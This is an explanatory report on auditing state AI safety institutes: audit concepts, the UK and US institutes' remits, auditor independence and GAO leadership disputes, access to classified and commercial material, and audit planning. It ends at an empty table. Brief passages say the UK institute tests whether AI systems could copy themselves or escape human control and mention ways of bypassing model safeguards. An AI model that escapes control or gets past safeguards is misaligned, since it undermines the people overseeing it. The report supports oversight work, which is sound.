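# Auditing state AI safety institutes: lessons from performance audits of government programmes

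## What performance audits and AI safety institutes do

A performance audit is an independent examination of whether a public body or programme is economical, efficient and effective. British officials usually call it a value-for-money study. Most democracies have a national audit office that examines the government, usually for its parliament, and performance audits make up much of what these offices publish. These offices include the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

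AI safety institutes are much newer, and the first were set up in late 2023. They are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. They spend public money to make AI safer, so an auditor can ask whether they work and are worth what they cost, just as with a road scheme or a hospital.

### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

A town council that grits its roads in winter can be judged on economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Economy is about the price of inputs, so the council is economical if it buys salt of the right quality as cheaply as it can. Efficiency is about how much road it treats with its salt and lorries. Two councils might spend the same on both, but one might treat twice as much road because it planned better routes. Effectiveness is about whether the gritting achieves its purpose, which is to prevent crashes on icy mornings.

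Effectiveness is usually the hardest of these to judge. Invoices mostly show whether the council overpaid for salt, and lorry logs show how much road it treated. Crash figures don't show whether the gritting worked, because a mild winter also reduces crashes. Auditors therefore separate outputs, which are what a body produces (kilometres of gritted road), from outcomes, which are what changes in the world as a result (fewer crashes). A council can produce outputs cheaply and quickly without achieving the outcome, for instance by gritting roads that nobody drives on. To credit the council with an outcome, an auditor needs some estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the gritting.

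### How a performance audit differs from other scrutiny

Financial auditors check the accounts. According to the National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), when the NAO certifies a department's accounts, it gives an opinion on whether they are true and fair and, in most cases, on whether the department spent the money as Parliament intended. A body can pass that check every year and achieve nothing. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), which covers the US department that houses the American AI institute, includes both financial and performance audits. One project is to determine whether the department's financial statements follow accounting principles. Another, a performance audit of a government testing facility, is to determine whether FirstNet, the authority behind a broadband network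 for emergency services, runs its test laboratory "effectively, efficiently, and in compliance with applicable requirements".

A programme evaluation is a study of what a programme caused, often done by researchers hired by the responsible department. Auditors use the same methods, and they often rely on an existing evaluation or criticise a department for never having commissioned one. The main difference is that auditors answer to the legislature. They also have a legal right to see papers, and they examine cost and management as well as effects. AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model, so "model test" is the safer term for that.

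Inspectors check particular sites or firms against set rules. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on AI risk, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave the example of the British factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is fair, since an AI safety institute looks more like an inspectorate than an auditor. A mill inspector would check whether a particular owner was employing children illegally, while a performance auditor would examine the inspectorate to assess whether its four inspectors had made any difference to the children.

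In a parliamentary inquiry, politicians take evidence, often in public, and draw their own conclusions. They can criticise the policy itself, which auditors generally don't do. Many inquiries start from an audit. For example, the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts bases most of its inquiries on NAO reports.

### From checking vouchers to judging results

Performance auditing grew out of financial auditing. A British act of 1866 created the post of Comptroller and Auditor General, whose job was to confirm that departments had spent money for the purposes Parliament had approved. The US Congress set up GAO in 1921, and for decades its clerks checked individual payment vouchers. As governments took on health services, weapons programmes and welfare schemes, legislators could learn less and less from correct vouchers about whether they had got what they paid for. GAO moved towards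 reviewing whole programmes after the Second World War and issued its first government auditing standards in 1972. In Britain, the National Audit Act of 1983 created the NAO and gave the Comptroller and Auditor General an explicit power to examine economy, efficiency and effectiveness.

The National Audit Office (NAO) works for Parliament and is independent of the civil service. Its head, Gareth Davies, is an Officer of the House of Commons. The Public Accounts Commission, a committee of MPs, approves the NAO's budget, so ministers do not make that decision. In 2025-26 the NAO had around 1,100 staff, certified 413 sets of accounts and published 61 value-for-money reports, including investigations and papers on lessons learned. It also supported 57 sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts, where MPs question officials about the auditors' findings.

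GAO does a similar job for Congress. Its reviews mostly begin with a committee's request or a requirement in law, though its head, the Comptroller General, can also start one. American departments also have inspectors general, a layer of audit that the UK lacks in this form. They work inside a department but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. Both GAO and an inspector general could therefore audit the US institute's performance.

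### What an institute does with a model

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Both bodies mainly obtain models, test them, report the weaknesses they find, and advise their governments.

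Obtaining models to test is difficult because the most important ones belong to private developers and may not be public yet. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements that the American centre signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse the tester, who then learns little about what the model could do if someone got past the refusals. Testers don't need an agreement for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. NIST lists several of the centre's assessments of such models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

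The AI Security Institute tests how far AI systems can assist cyber attacks and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. It also looks at whether systems behave as their makers intend, whether they could copy themselves or escape human control, and how they might be used to influence people. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Some of its testing software is free for anyone to use, and several other national institutes have adopted the main tool, Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

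CAISSI's remit covers a narrower range of risks but is broader in other areas. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tests of dangerous capabilities focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems, tracks international competition, and helps write voluntary standards. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which has little to do with testing models. An auditor who judged the centre purely as a safety body would assess only part of its job.

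When testers find a weakness in a model or its safeguards, they tell the developer, who decides what to do about it. NIST describes the aim of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in its list of CAISI's tasks lets the centre order a fix or hold back a release. The UK institute is in much the same position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of it, credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

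Advice to government is harder for outsiders to see because much of it is confidential. The UK institute briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and some of its advice goes directly to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That announcement also describes two pilots in which officials used AI to check government computer systems, helping to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses. These weaknesses were in the government's systems, not in AI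 models, so they do not belong in a count of the institute's findings.

The US centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who give feedback on its tests and sometimes take part in them. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support model tests when agencies buy AI.

### Other countries and the EU

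Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, which vary a good deal. Japan's institute, set up in February 2024, is part of a government technology agency and has put much of its effort into guidance on how to test AI systems. France chose in early 2025 to link existing public bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. An auditor of the French arrangement would first have to work out whose budget and results to examine.

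The EU AI Office is the exception. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little record yet of how the office uses them. An auditor would have to take into account that the UK institute has few options when a developer ignores its findings, but can reasonably ask why the AI Office did not use its powers in the same situation.

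### Which department the UK institute belongs to

The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, although sources from late 2026 disagree about which department is its parent. An auditor needs to know this to establish which officials must answer for the money. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move on 22 July 2026, as part of a reorganisation that divided the work of the institute's previous parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), among other departments. In October the Cabinet Office and the institute issued joint announcements.

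The confusion comes largely from the institute's own website. At the end of November, the footer of the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's letter still placed the institute within DSIT. That looks like standard text that nobody had updated, and a formal government announcement outweighs it. DSIT still matters for an audit, however, because the institute spent its first two and a half years there. The NAO's financial audit of DSIT's 2025-26 accounts came out on 16 July 2026, six days before the announcement. Anyone examining the institute's whole history will need records from both departments.

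### What auditors have examined in AI so far

Auditors have been looking at AI for several years, mostly at how governments themselves use it. In 2021 GAO published a framework for holding agencies to account for their AI systems, with questions for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. In December 2023 it reviewed the lists that federal agencies keep of their own AI projects. The lists included about 1,200 current and planned uses, and some were incomplete or wrong. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four.

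For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that September, GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three sets of guidance. It found 94 AI requirements that applied across the federal government and ten bodies that oversee or advise on AI. Officials at two White House offices, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, declined to meet the auditors, although the latter sent written comments. GAO calls this work a performance audit and followed its normal auditing standards, which require auditors to gather "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings. But work labelled a performance audit does not necessarily test effectiveness. This review describes who has to do what, without judging whether any of the 94 requirements achieves anything, and it does not assess the AI centre at NIST.

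The National Audit Office (NAO) has similarly focused on the government's own use of AI. This was the subject of its 2024 report *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, which was addressed to the Cabinet Office and DSIT, the two departments that have housed the institute. In 2026 the NAO followed up with a guide for the audit committees of public bodies. According to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, the NAO warns the committees against assuming that productivity gains from AI will turn into savings for the whole organisation.

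In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), the National Audit Office expects to have only a small number of case studies on government AI in 2026-27, and does not expect such audits to become routine until the 2030s. It plans value-for-money work on whether AI improves public services and whether departments manage risks such as bias and poor data. Those questions are sensible for a benefits office that uses AI to sort claims, but of limited help in auditing a body whose job is to find flaws in another organisation's model.

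### Has anyone audited an institute?

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no published performance audit of an AI safety institute anywhere. The evidence is best for the UK and the US, but it has gaps even there.

On 24 November 2026, the *Science and innovation* page of the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) listed no recent or forthcoming study of the country's AI safety institute. The forthcoming studies concern medicine prices, military drones and digital networks. The closest published report, from March 2026, covers DSIT's investment in research infrastructure. The NAO files its work under many topics, so a study of the institute could be listed under another.

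In the US, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General planned two projects on NIST for the 2026 fiscal year, one on grants to manufacturing institutes and one on payments under the semiconductor subsidy programme. Neither covers the AI centre. But the plan dates from March 2026, the inspector general expected to add to it, and that fiscal year ended in September. The plan would not include an audit that began this autumn or a GAO review still under way. For Japan, France and the other countries, we can say only that no audit is widely known.

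This is not very surprising, since the institutes are about three years old at most and small compared with everything else an auditor covers. The Commerce inspector general covers 13 bureaus and issues an average of 29 audit and evaluation reports a year. It came close to auditing an AI institute in May 2026, when it published its *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), on a public catalogue of security flaws in software. The auditors asked how effectively NIST was processing the flaws submitted to it, and whether its plan for clearing a large backlog would last. An auditor could ask much the same of an AI institute, such as how many weaknesses it reports, how quickly, and with what backlog.

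The answers would cover an institute's efficiency but not the harder question of how to show that its tests reduce risk. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 model tests, and the British institute has found dozens of weaknesses. These are outputs, like kilometres of road gritted. A reported weakness has made someone safer only if the developer fixed it, the fix held, the developer was unlikely to have found the flaw unaided, and someone would probably have come to harm from it otherwise. Counts of tests and findings don't show whether any of these conditions were met.

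## Choosing an auditor and protecting its independence

Nobody appears to have audited an AI safety institute, so a legislature that wants an audit must first choose an auditor. Its options include the national audit office, an evaluation unit in the institute's own department, an inspector general, a parliamentary committee, a panel of outside experts, and an AI safety institute from another country.

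A good auditor is independent of the institute and of the ministers responsible for it. It also needs enough technical skill to understand model tests, access to secret material, and the power to publish what it finds. None of the six possible auditors meets all four requirements.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Independence | Skill in AI | Access to secrets | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
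| National audit office | Strong in law | Limited, but it can hire | Broad legal rights, with gaps for intelligence | Strong |
| Departmental evaluation unit | Weak | Mixed | Good inside the department | Usually needs ministers' consent |
| Inspector general (US) | Fair, but the president can dismiss them | Limited | Good inside the department | Strong |
| Parliamentary committee | Independent of officials, but partisan | Low | Usually poor | Strong |
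| Expert peer review | Depends on who pays and who sits on the panel | High | Whatever the institute agrees to show | Depends on the contract |
| Counterpart institute abroad | Doubtful, since the two work together | High | Depends on agreements between governments | Needs both sides' consent |

An evaluation unit inside the department would be the quickest choice. Its staff know how to estimate a programme's effects, and they already work under the department's security rules. But they answer to the same ministers as the institute, and those ministers can usually delay or soften a report. In Britain, the central evaluation unit and the institute are especially close. The unit, called the Evaluation Task Force, began in 2021 as a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and the Cabinet Office now runs the institute.

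American inspectors general are more independent of their agencies, because they also report to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general also knows NIST, having evaluated its database of software flaws. But inspectors general have little job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

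A parliamentary committee can question ministers in public, publish what it likes, and ask whether the institute should have stronger legal powers. But most committees have few staff and rarely see classified papers, and their members belong to political parties, so they are better at following up an audit than at doing one.

The US National Academies have sent panels of expert peer reviewers to NIST's laboratories since 1959, and a similar panel could judge the quality of an institute's tests better than any auditor. However, NIST requests and pays for those reviews, and a panel has no legal right to documents the laboratory would rather withhold. Who pays matters a good deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by factories often reported falsely low pollution.

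A counterpart institute abroad would have the right skills, but it would be auditing a partner. The British and American institutes tested models jointly in 2024, and several national institutes use the same British testing software. If the auditing institute found serious faults in its partner's methods, its own methods might have the same faults. It would also depend on that partner's goodwill for their next joint project.

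The national audit office has the best combination of independence, access and power to publish. It is weaker on technical skill, but that is the easiest of the four to buy. The office can hire a machine learning researcher for six months, whereas a panel of researchers can't buy the legal right to see the institute's files. It is therefore sensible for the audit office to lead, with outside experts working for it and a committee holding hearings on the result, but this only works if the office is independent.

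### The Lima and Mexico declarations

The main international standards come from INTOSAI, the world body of national audit offices, which it calls "supreme audit institutions" (SAIs). Its members adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977 and the Mexico Declaration in 2007. INTOSAI's 2009 booklet, *Lima Declaration Mexico Declaration*, contains both.

The Lima Declaration says that an audit office can do its job objectively only if it is independent of the bodies it audits and protected from outside influence. It accepts that no state body can be completely independent, because it is part of the state, so it asks for enough independence to do the work, established in the constitution and protected by a supreme court. *What is SAI independence*, a guide from the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices, describes two parts of this independence. An office has functional independence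 if it sets its own programme and drafts its reports freely, and financial independence if it can ask parliament directly for money and spend it as it sees fit.

The Mexico Declaration turned this into eight principles, which are, in plain terms:

1. The law spells out the office's independence, and the state follows that law in practice.
2. The head of the office has a long, fixed term and legal immunity for official acts, and the executive does not control appointment or removal.
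3. The office has a broad mandate and chooses its own topics and methods.
4. It has unrestricted access to the information it needs.
5. It has a right and a duty to report on its work.
6. It decides what goes into its reports and when they come out, and is free to publish them.
7. There is an effective way to follow up its recommendations.
8. It has enough money and staff, and the executive does not control them.

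The declarations are not treaties, so a government that ignores them breaks no international law. They also describe an ideal, and INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the current edition, states that no audit office meets all of the detailed provisions. A legislator should therefore use the principles to find an office's weak points, without expecting full compliance.

The third principle also includes the usual rule that auditors do not audit policy itself unless the law requires them to. An auditor could ask how well a British or American institute runs its voluntary tests, but would not normally ask whether the tests should be compulsory.

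### What fails without each safeguard

**Appointment and removal.** An auditor whom ministers can easily dismiss has a strong reason to avoid embarrassing them. In 2020 Ghana's president told the country's auditor general, Daniel Domelevo, to take accumulated leave, which kept him out of the office for months. Ghana's Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional in 2023, long after Domelevo had left the post. Similarly, an auditor who wants a second term has to please whoever grants it. According to the National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026), the head of the NAO serves a non-renewable ten-year term. The prime minister proposes a candidate with the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, the House of Commons requests the appointment, and the monarch makes it.

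A government that can't dismiss an auditor may still be able to cut the office's budget. A study of an AI institute would then be easy to drop, because it needs expensive specialists and no law requires it. Relying on fees from audited bodies can also put an auditor's independence at risk. Parliament pays for most of the NAO's work, so the office doesn't depend on income from the departments it criticises, and those departments can't replace it after a critical report.

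If ministers chose the audit topics, they might ask auditors to study how the institute buys computers but never whether its tests make anyone safer. Even if every report were accurate, Parliament would not learn what it most needed to know. The National Audit Office decides for itself which value-for-money studies to carry out. In the US, GAO carried out its 2025 review of federal AI requirements on the Comptroller General's own authority. The INTOSAI declarations also allow legislatures to request particular audits, and a request may be the only way to start one on a subject this new.

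Without access to records, auditors have to rely on the institute's own account. They might see a list of weaknesses that developers fixed, but not the emails in which a developer declined to fix others. Auditors also need a way to enforce their right of access. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of a task force on energy policy. A federal court dismissed the case because it found that GAO had no standing, and GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened GAO's legal position in 2017.

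An auditor needs to be free to publish its findings, because otherwise they reach only those who already had a chance to fix the problem. Around 1990, the UK's National Audit Office investigated Al-Yamamah, a very large British arms deal with Saudi Arabia. In 1992 the Committee of Public Accounts decided not to release the report, largely to protect relations with the Saudi government, and it remains unpublished. Parliament made that decision, not ministers, so independence from the executive does not guarantee publication. An AI institute's work touches on national security, allies and large companies, so someone will probably make similar arguments against publishing an audit of it.

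### Measuring independence around the world

The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) states that audit offices that lack independence can't use their powers effectively. The World Bank's 2021 index scored the independence of audit offices in 118 countries on ten indicators, but a single round of scores can't show a trend. The INTOSAI Development Initiative, which surveys audit offices every three years, reported in its 2020 stocktaking that their independence had weakened since 2017, including in access to information.

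Both measures have limits. The survey relies heavily on what audit offices report about themselves, and an office under pressure may not want to admit it. An index that looks mainly at laws can miss a change in how governments behave. For example, the laws that protect GAO have hardly changed since 2024, yet its position has become much less secure.

### GAO in 2025 and 2026

GAO's main dispute with the Trump administration is about impoundment, which is when a president withholds money that Congress has approved. A 1974 law restricts this. GAO reports to Congress on whether a president has broken the law, and it has repeatedly found that the administration did. On 25 September 2026 President Trump moved to cancel $810 million so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. Four days later GAO issued a decision, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026),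 which found the cancellation unlawful, as Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported.

The White House rejects these findings. Its budget director, Russ Vought, responded that GAO "has become hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The administration also argues that GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to the legislature. GAO itself cited its place in the legislature in May 2025, when it refused to let the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, assign staff to it.

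GAO can sue to release withheld money but had not done so by mid-November. Rosenberg (2026) explained in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that this power has become more important because a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that only GAO may have standing to bring such cases.

The pressure on GAO's budget has come from the House of Representatives. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut. In May 2026 the committee advanced a bill that would cut funding by 25% for the 2027 fiscal year and bar GAO from suing over impoundment unless Congress specifically authorised it. The Senate's draft omits that restriction and would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6%, to $860 million, according to Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. The outcome was still open on 5 December,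 and Congress had until 11 December to agree on funding or extend it temporarily.

The White House budget office has resisted some of GAO's requests for information. In 2025 it refused to meet GAO's auditors during their review of AI requirements. They could still do the review because they relied mostly on published laws and orders, and could interview officials elsewhere, including one from Commerce. An audit of the AI centre would be much easier to obstruct, since most of the evidence about its tests is unpublished.

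### Who will lead GAO

The most serious question is who will succeed Gene Dodaro, whose 15-year term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025. His chief operating officer, Orice Williams Brown, became acting Comptroller General the next day. According to GAO's page *Comptroller General*, an acting head has all the powers of the post and stays until the Senate confirms a successor.

The president nominates the Comptroller General, even though the Comptroller General works for Congress. Congress tried to limit the president's influence with a 1980 law that created a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates. This time the commission never met to consider anyone. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, which has been fighting GAO.

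The old process was less harmonious than some critics of the nomination suggest. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes two occasions when the commission could not agree and each party sent its own list. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, cited the more recent one to argue that Democrats could simply submit names again. But on both occasions the commission had interviewed candidates and deliberated for months. In 1998 the Senate confirmed David Walker, who had been on both parties' lists and President Clinton's.

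Ueland has many years of experience as a senior Senate aide, so the objections to his nomination are mostly about independence. Goldsmith (2026) asked in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?* whether someone from an office that has tried to weaken Congress's control of spending can credibly lead the agency meant to defend that control. Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* that at a hearing on 19 November Ueland denied being a "plant" and promised to oversee the administration. The promise persuaded at least one Republican doubter, Senator John Curtis, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

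The committee approved Ueland's nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Democrat opposed. But Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, blocked it from a group vote with other nominees (Heckman 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). Senate leaders then left Ueland out of the group. As of 5 December the nomination was still pending, but it needed a separate vote in the few weeks before Democrats take control of the Senate (Anderson 2026, *GAO Watchdog*).

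A long fixed term protects a Comptroller General from later pressure but does not prevent a bad appointment. If the Senate confirms Ueland this month, the term could run until 2041. Readers would have some reason to doubt a favourable GAO report on an institute that belongs to the administration Ueland served, even if Ueland turned out to be a fair auditor.

A congressional committee can reduce this risk for an AI audit by requesting the audit itself and specifying the main questions, so that less depends on the Comptroller General's choice of topic. It could also ask the Commerce inspector general to examine some of the same records. Although both auditors currently have weaknesses, it would be harder to pressure both than to pressure one.

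### Seeing classified material

An institute's files may include classified intelligence on hostile states, test questions about biological weapons that would be dangerous to publish, and methods that still work for bypassing a model's safeguards. An auditor who sees none of this can check the institute's budget and staffing but not much of its central work.

The National Audit Office (NAO) has legal rights of access to the documents and staff of the bodies it audits, including for secret work. NAO staff with security clearance audit the accounts of the British intelligence agencies. Most of the detail is not made public, and the Cabinet Office's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2025-26* (2026) gives only a summary of how the agencies used their resources. Parliament scrutinises them more closely through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see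 classified papers. The AI Security Institute is not an intelligence agency, so the NAO should be able to use its ordinary powers there.

GAO has weaker access to intelligence records. It has a general right to agency records, but it can't sue for those about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, intelligence agencies are to cooperate with GAO in general but may withhold information about core work such as collecting and analysing intelligence. The American AI centre is part of the Department of Commerce, so GAO should be able to get most of the centre's own files. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, which gives feedback on the centre's tests. Auditors might see the centre's records of that exchange but not the NSA's.

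Auditors usually report on secret work in two versions. GAO often gives Congress a classified or restricted report and then publishes a shorter one without the sensitive details. For an AI institute, the public version could give the number of serious weaknesses found, the share that developers fixed and how long the fixes took. A secret annex could name the models and describe the flaws. The public version should mention the annex and identify any conclusion that depends on it, so that readers can tell how much they are taking on trust.

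The institute should not decide alone what goes into the annex, because officials can use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. A fair rule would let the institute object to a particular passage if it explains the specific harm, and let the auditor make the final decision on anything that isn't formally classified. The Lima Declaration supports a similar approach, in which auditors should generally report on all their work and weigh protected interests against the benefits of disclosure when the two conflict.

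### Seeing developers' secrets

Commercial secrets raise a different problem, because developers share their models voluntarily. An auditor has the right to see papers that the institute holds, including those a developer supplied in confidence, but generally not papers that only the developer has. If the institute reports a weakness to a developer by telephone and keeps no note of the reply, the auditor may have no way to find out what happened next.

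Audits also risk making developers share less. A company that lets ten government testers try an unreleased model may not want auditors, their consultants and a committee of politicians to read the results.

The best time to settle the auditor's access is when the institute signs an agreement with a developer. Each agreement could allow the national auditor to see test reports and correspondence under the same duty of confidence as the institute's own staff. It could also require the developer to tell the institute what it did about each weakness, so that the auditor could see that information too. Auditors would rarely need the model itself. They could read the most sensitive papers on the institute's premises and take away only notes that both sides had checked for trade secrets.

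Confidentiality must have limits, however. The Lima Declaration asks auditors to protect industrial and trade secrets when they report on companies in which the state has a stake, and the same approach seems reasonable here. But the fact that a developer ignored a serious warning should not count as a trade secret. At the very least, the auditor should be able to publish how often developers ignored such warnings.

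### Whether auditors can judge AI

Many AI researchers would object, with some justification, that auditors don't know enough to do this work. In the National Audit Office's latest account of its own work, the head of financial audit describes a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, as the first practical step in using AI. An office at that stage is not ready to judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons is any good. It could easily accept a weak test because the paperwork was tidy, or criticise a sound one for breaking a rule that makes no sense in research.

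Much of an audit needs no special knowledge of AI. Auditors can check whether the institute tracks the weaknesses it reports, whether developers respond, and whether officials use its advice. They already examine submarines and cancer drugs without being able to design either. They need AI expertise mainly to judge whether the tests measure what the institute thinks they measure.

Auditors can bring in outside experts for those questions. The Lima Declaration allows this when an audit office's own staff lack a skill. GAO has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019 and regularly convenes panels of specialists with help from the National Academies.

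Many of the people who know most about testing advanced models have worked for the developers, and others hope to. Some still own shares that would lose value if an audit led to tighter rules. Some have signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI also had departing staff sign promises not to criticise the company for a time, but dropped this requirement in 2024 after the terms became public. Academics may depend on developers for research money or free use of models. Experts from the institutes may be assessing former colleagues or methods they helped to invent.

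Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave very few people with recent experience of the most advanced models. It makes more sense to restrict people's roles according to how much their connections matter. Someone who holds shares in a developer, or is negotiating for a job there, should not advise on the audit. Someone who left a developer three years ago and has sold their shares could advise on test methods, but should stay away from findings about that company. The audit office should publish these connections with the report. American government auditing standards already require auditors to check an outside specialist's independence as well as their qualifications.

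The office can also look for experts outside AI companies. Statisticians can judge whether a test used enough trials, and biosecurity specialists can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. People who test banks' security know how to report flaws to a company that doesn't want to hear about them. None of them would fully replace someone who has built a large model, but together they could check much of what that person told the auditors.

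Experts should advise, but the auditors should write the conclusions. If two advisers disagree about whether a test is valid, the report should set out the disagreement. The auditors also need to know enough to notice when an adviser is steering them. For that reason, an audit office that expects to examine an institute more than once should hire at least a few permanent staff who can run a model test themselves.

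## Setting the audit question and the standards to judge by

Auditors plan a performance audit before they collect most of the evidence. Planning matters especially for an AI safety institute, because no law sets how many weaknesses the British or American institute must find or how much risk it must remove. The auditor has to define success, and then choose a question that can be answered from the records.

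INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (ISSAI 3000, 2019) is the international standard for performance audits. Audit offices can adopt it in full or write their own standards from the same principles. American government auditors use the "Yellow Book". Its current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors prepare much the same plan under either standard.

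### What goes into the plan

The plan starts with an objective, which auditors usually write as a question. ISSAI 3000 requires it to relate to economy, efficiency or effectiveness. A suitable question is "How effectively does the institute get serious weaknesses in advanced models fixed?" This is better than "Has the institute made AI safe?", because the answer to that depends mostly on developers and auditors could not settle it from any set of files. "Did the institute follow its testing procedures?" is easy to answer, but the answer could be yes for an institute that achieves nothing. The auditor can split the main question into smaller ones about access, testing, reporting and follow-up. ISSAI 3000 requires that these do not overlap and that together they answer the main question.

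The scope of an audit is the activities, records and period that it covers. For the UK institute, the scope might be every serious weakness that it reported to a developer between January 2025 and June 2026. Stopping in June gives developers some months to fix a weakness before auditors check. The US centre's task list has it leading only unclassified tests, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. An audit of only the centre's own tests could therefore miss some of the government's most important ones.

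The auditor then sets the audit criteria, which are the standards it will use to judge its findings. ISSAI 3000 says they should be relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective. "The institute reports many weaknesses" fails as a criterion because nobody can say what counts as many. "The institute tells the developer about every serious weakness within five working days" is much better, provided the auditor also defines "serious".

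The evidence plan matches each question to the documents, data and interviews that could answer it. Auditors usually do a short preliminary study to check that the data exist. An AI institute may not have them, but the audit can still go ahead, because ISSAI 3000 treats a lack of reliable information as a possible reason to choose a topic. Auditors should tell Parliament if an institute with a budget of £66 million a year kept no record of whether developers fixed the problems it found.

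The Yellow Book requires auditors to write down their plan and update it when the audit changes significantly. Their managers can then check whether the work is likely to produce a useful report and whether the team has enough specialists. GAO warns that auditors may not be free to adjust objectives that come from a law or a legislative committee. A committee that requests an audit of an institute should therefore set the main question and leave the detailed ones to the auditors, because they will learn a lot in the first few weeks.

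### Results, problems or systems

ISSAI 3000 offers three approaches, which auditors can combine. In a result-based audit, they compare what a programme achieved with its aims. This is easiest with a clear target, such as vaccinating 95% of children. In a problem-based audit, they start from something that has plainly gone wrong, such as a doubling of hospital waiting times, and look for the cause. In a system-based audit, they examine whether the body is well managed, for example whether it sets priorities, keeps good records and acts on what it learns.

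A system-based audit suits a young institute best, at least for its first audit. INTOSAI considers this approach useful when a body's intended outcomes are unclear or people don't agree on what the problem is, and both are true of the institutes. Such an audit would also reveal missing records early enough for the institute to start keeping them.

However, a well-managed body can still achieve little. An institute might have excellent procedures for reporting weaknesses to developers, but the developers might ignore the reports. The first audit should therefore include a few questions about results, such as what share of the reported weaknesses developers fixed. Later audits could concentrate on results once several years of data are available. A problem-based audit would make sense if something specific went wrong, for instance if developers kept releasing models before the institute had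 finished testing them.

### The steps from a model test to less harm

A theory of change is a step-by-step account of how a body's activities are supposed to lead to its intended outcome. For model testing it has seven links. The auditor can use each link to frame a question and work out where to look for the answer.

| Link | Audit question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
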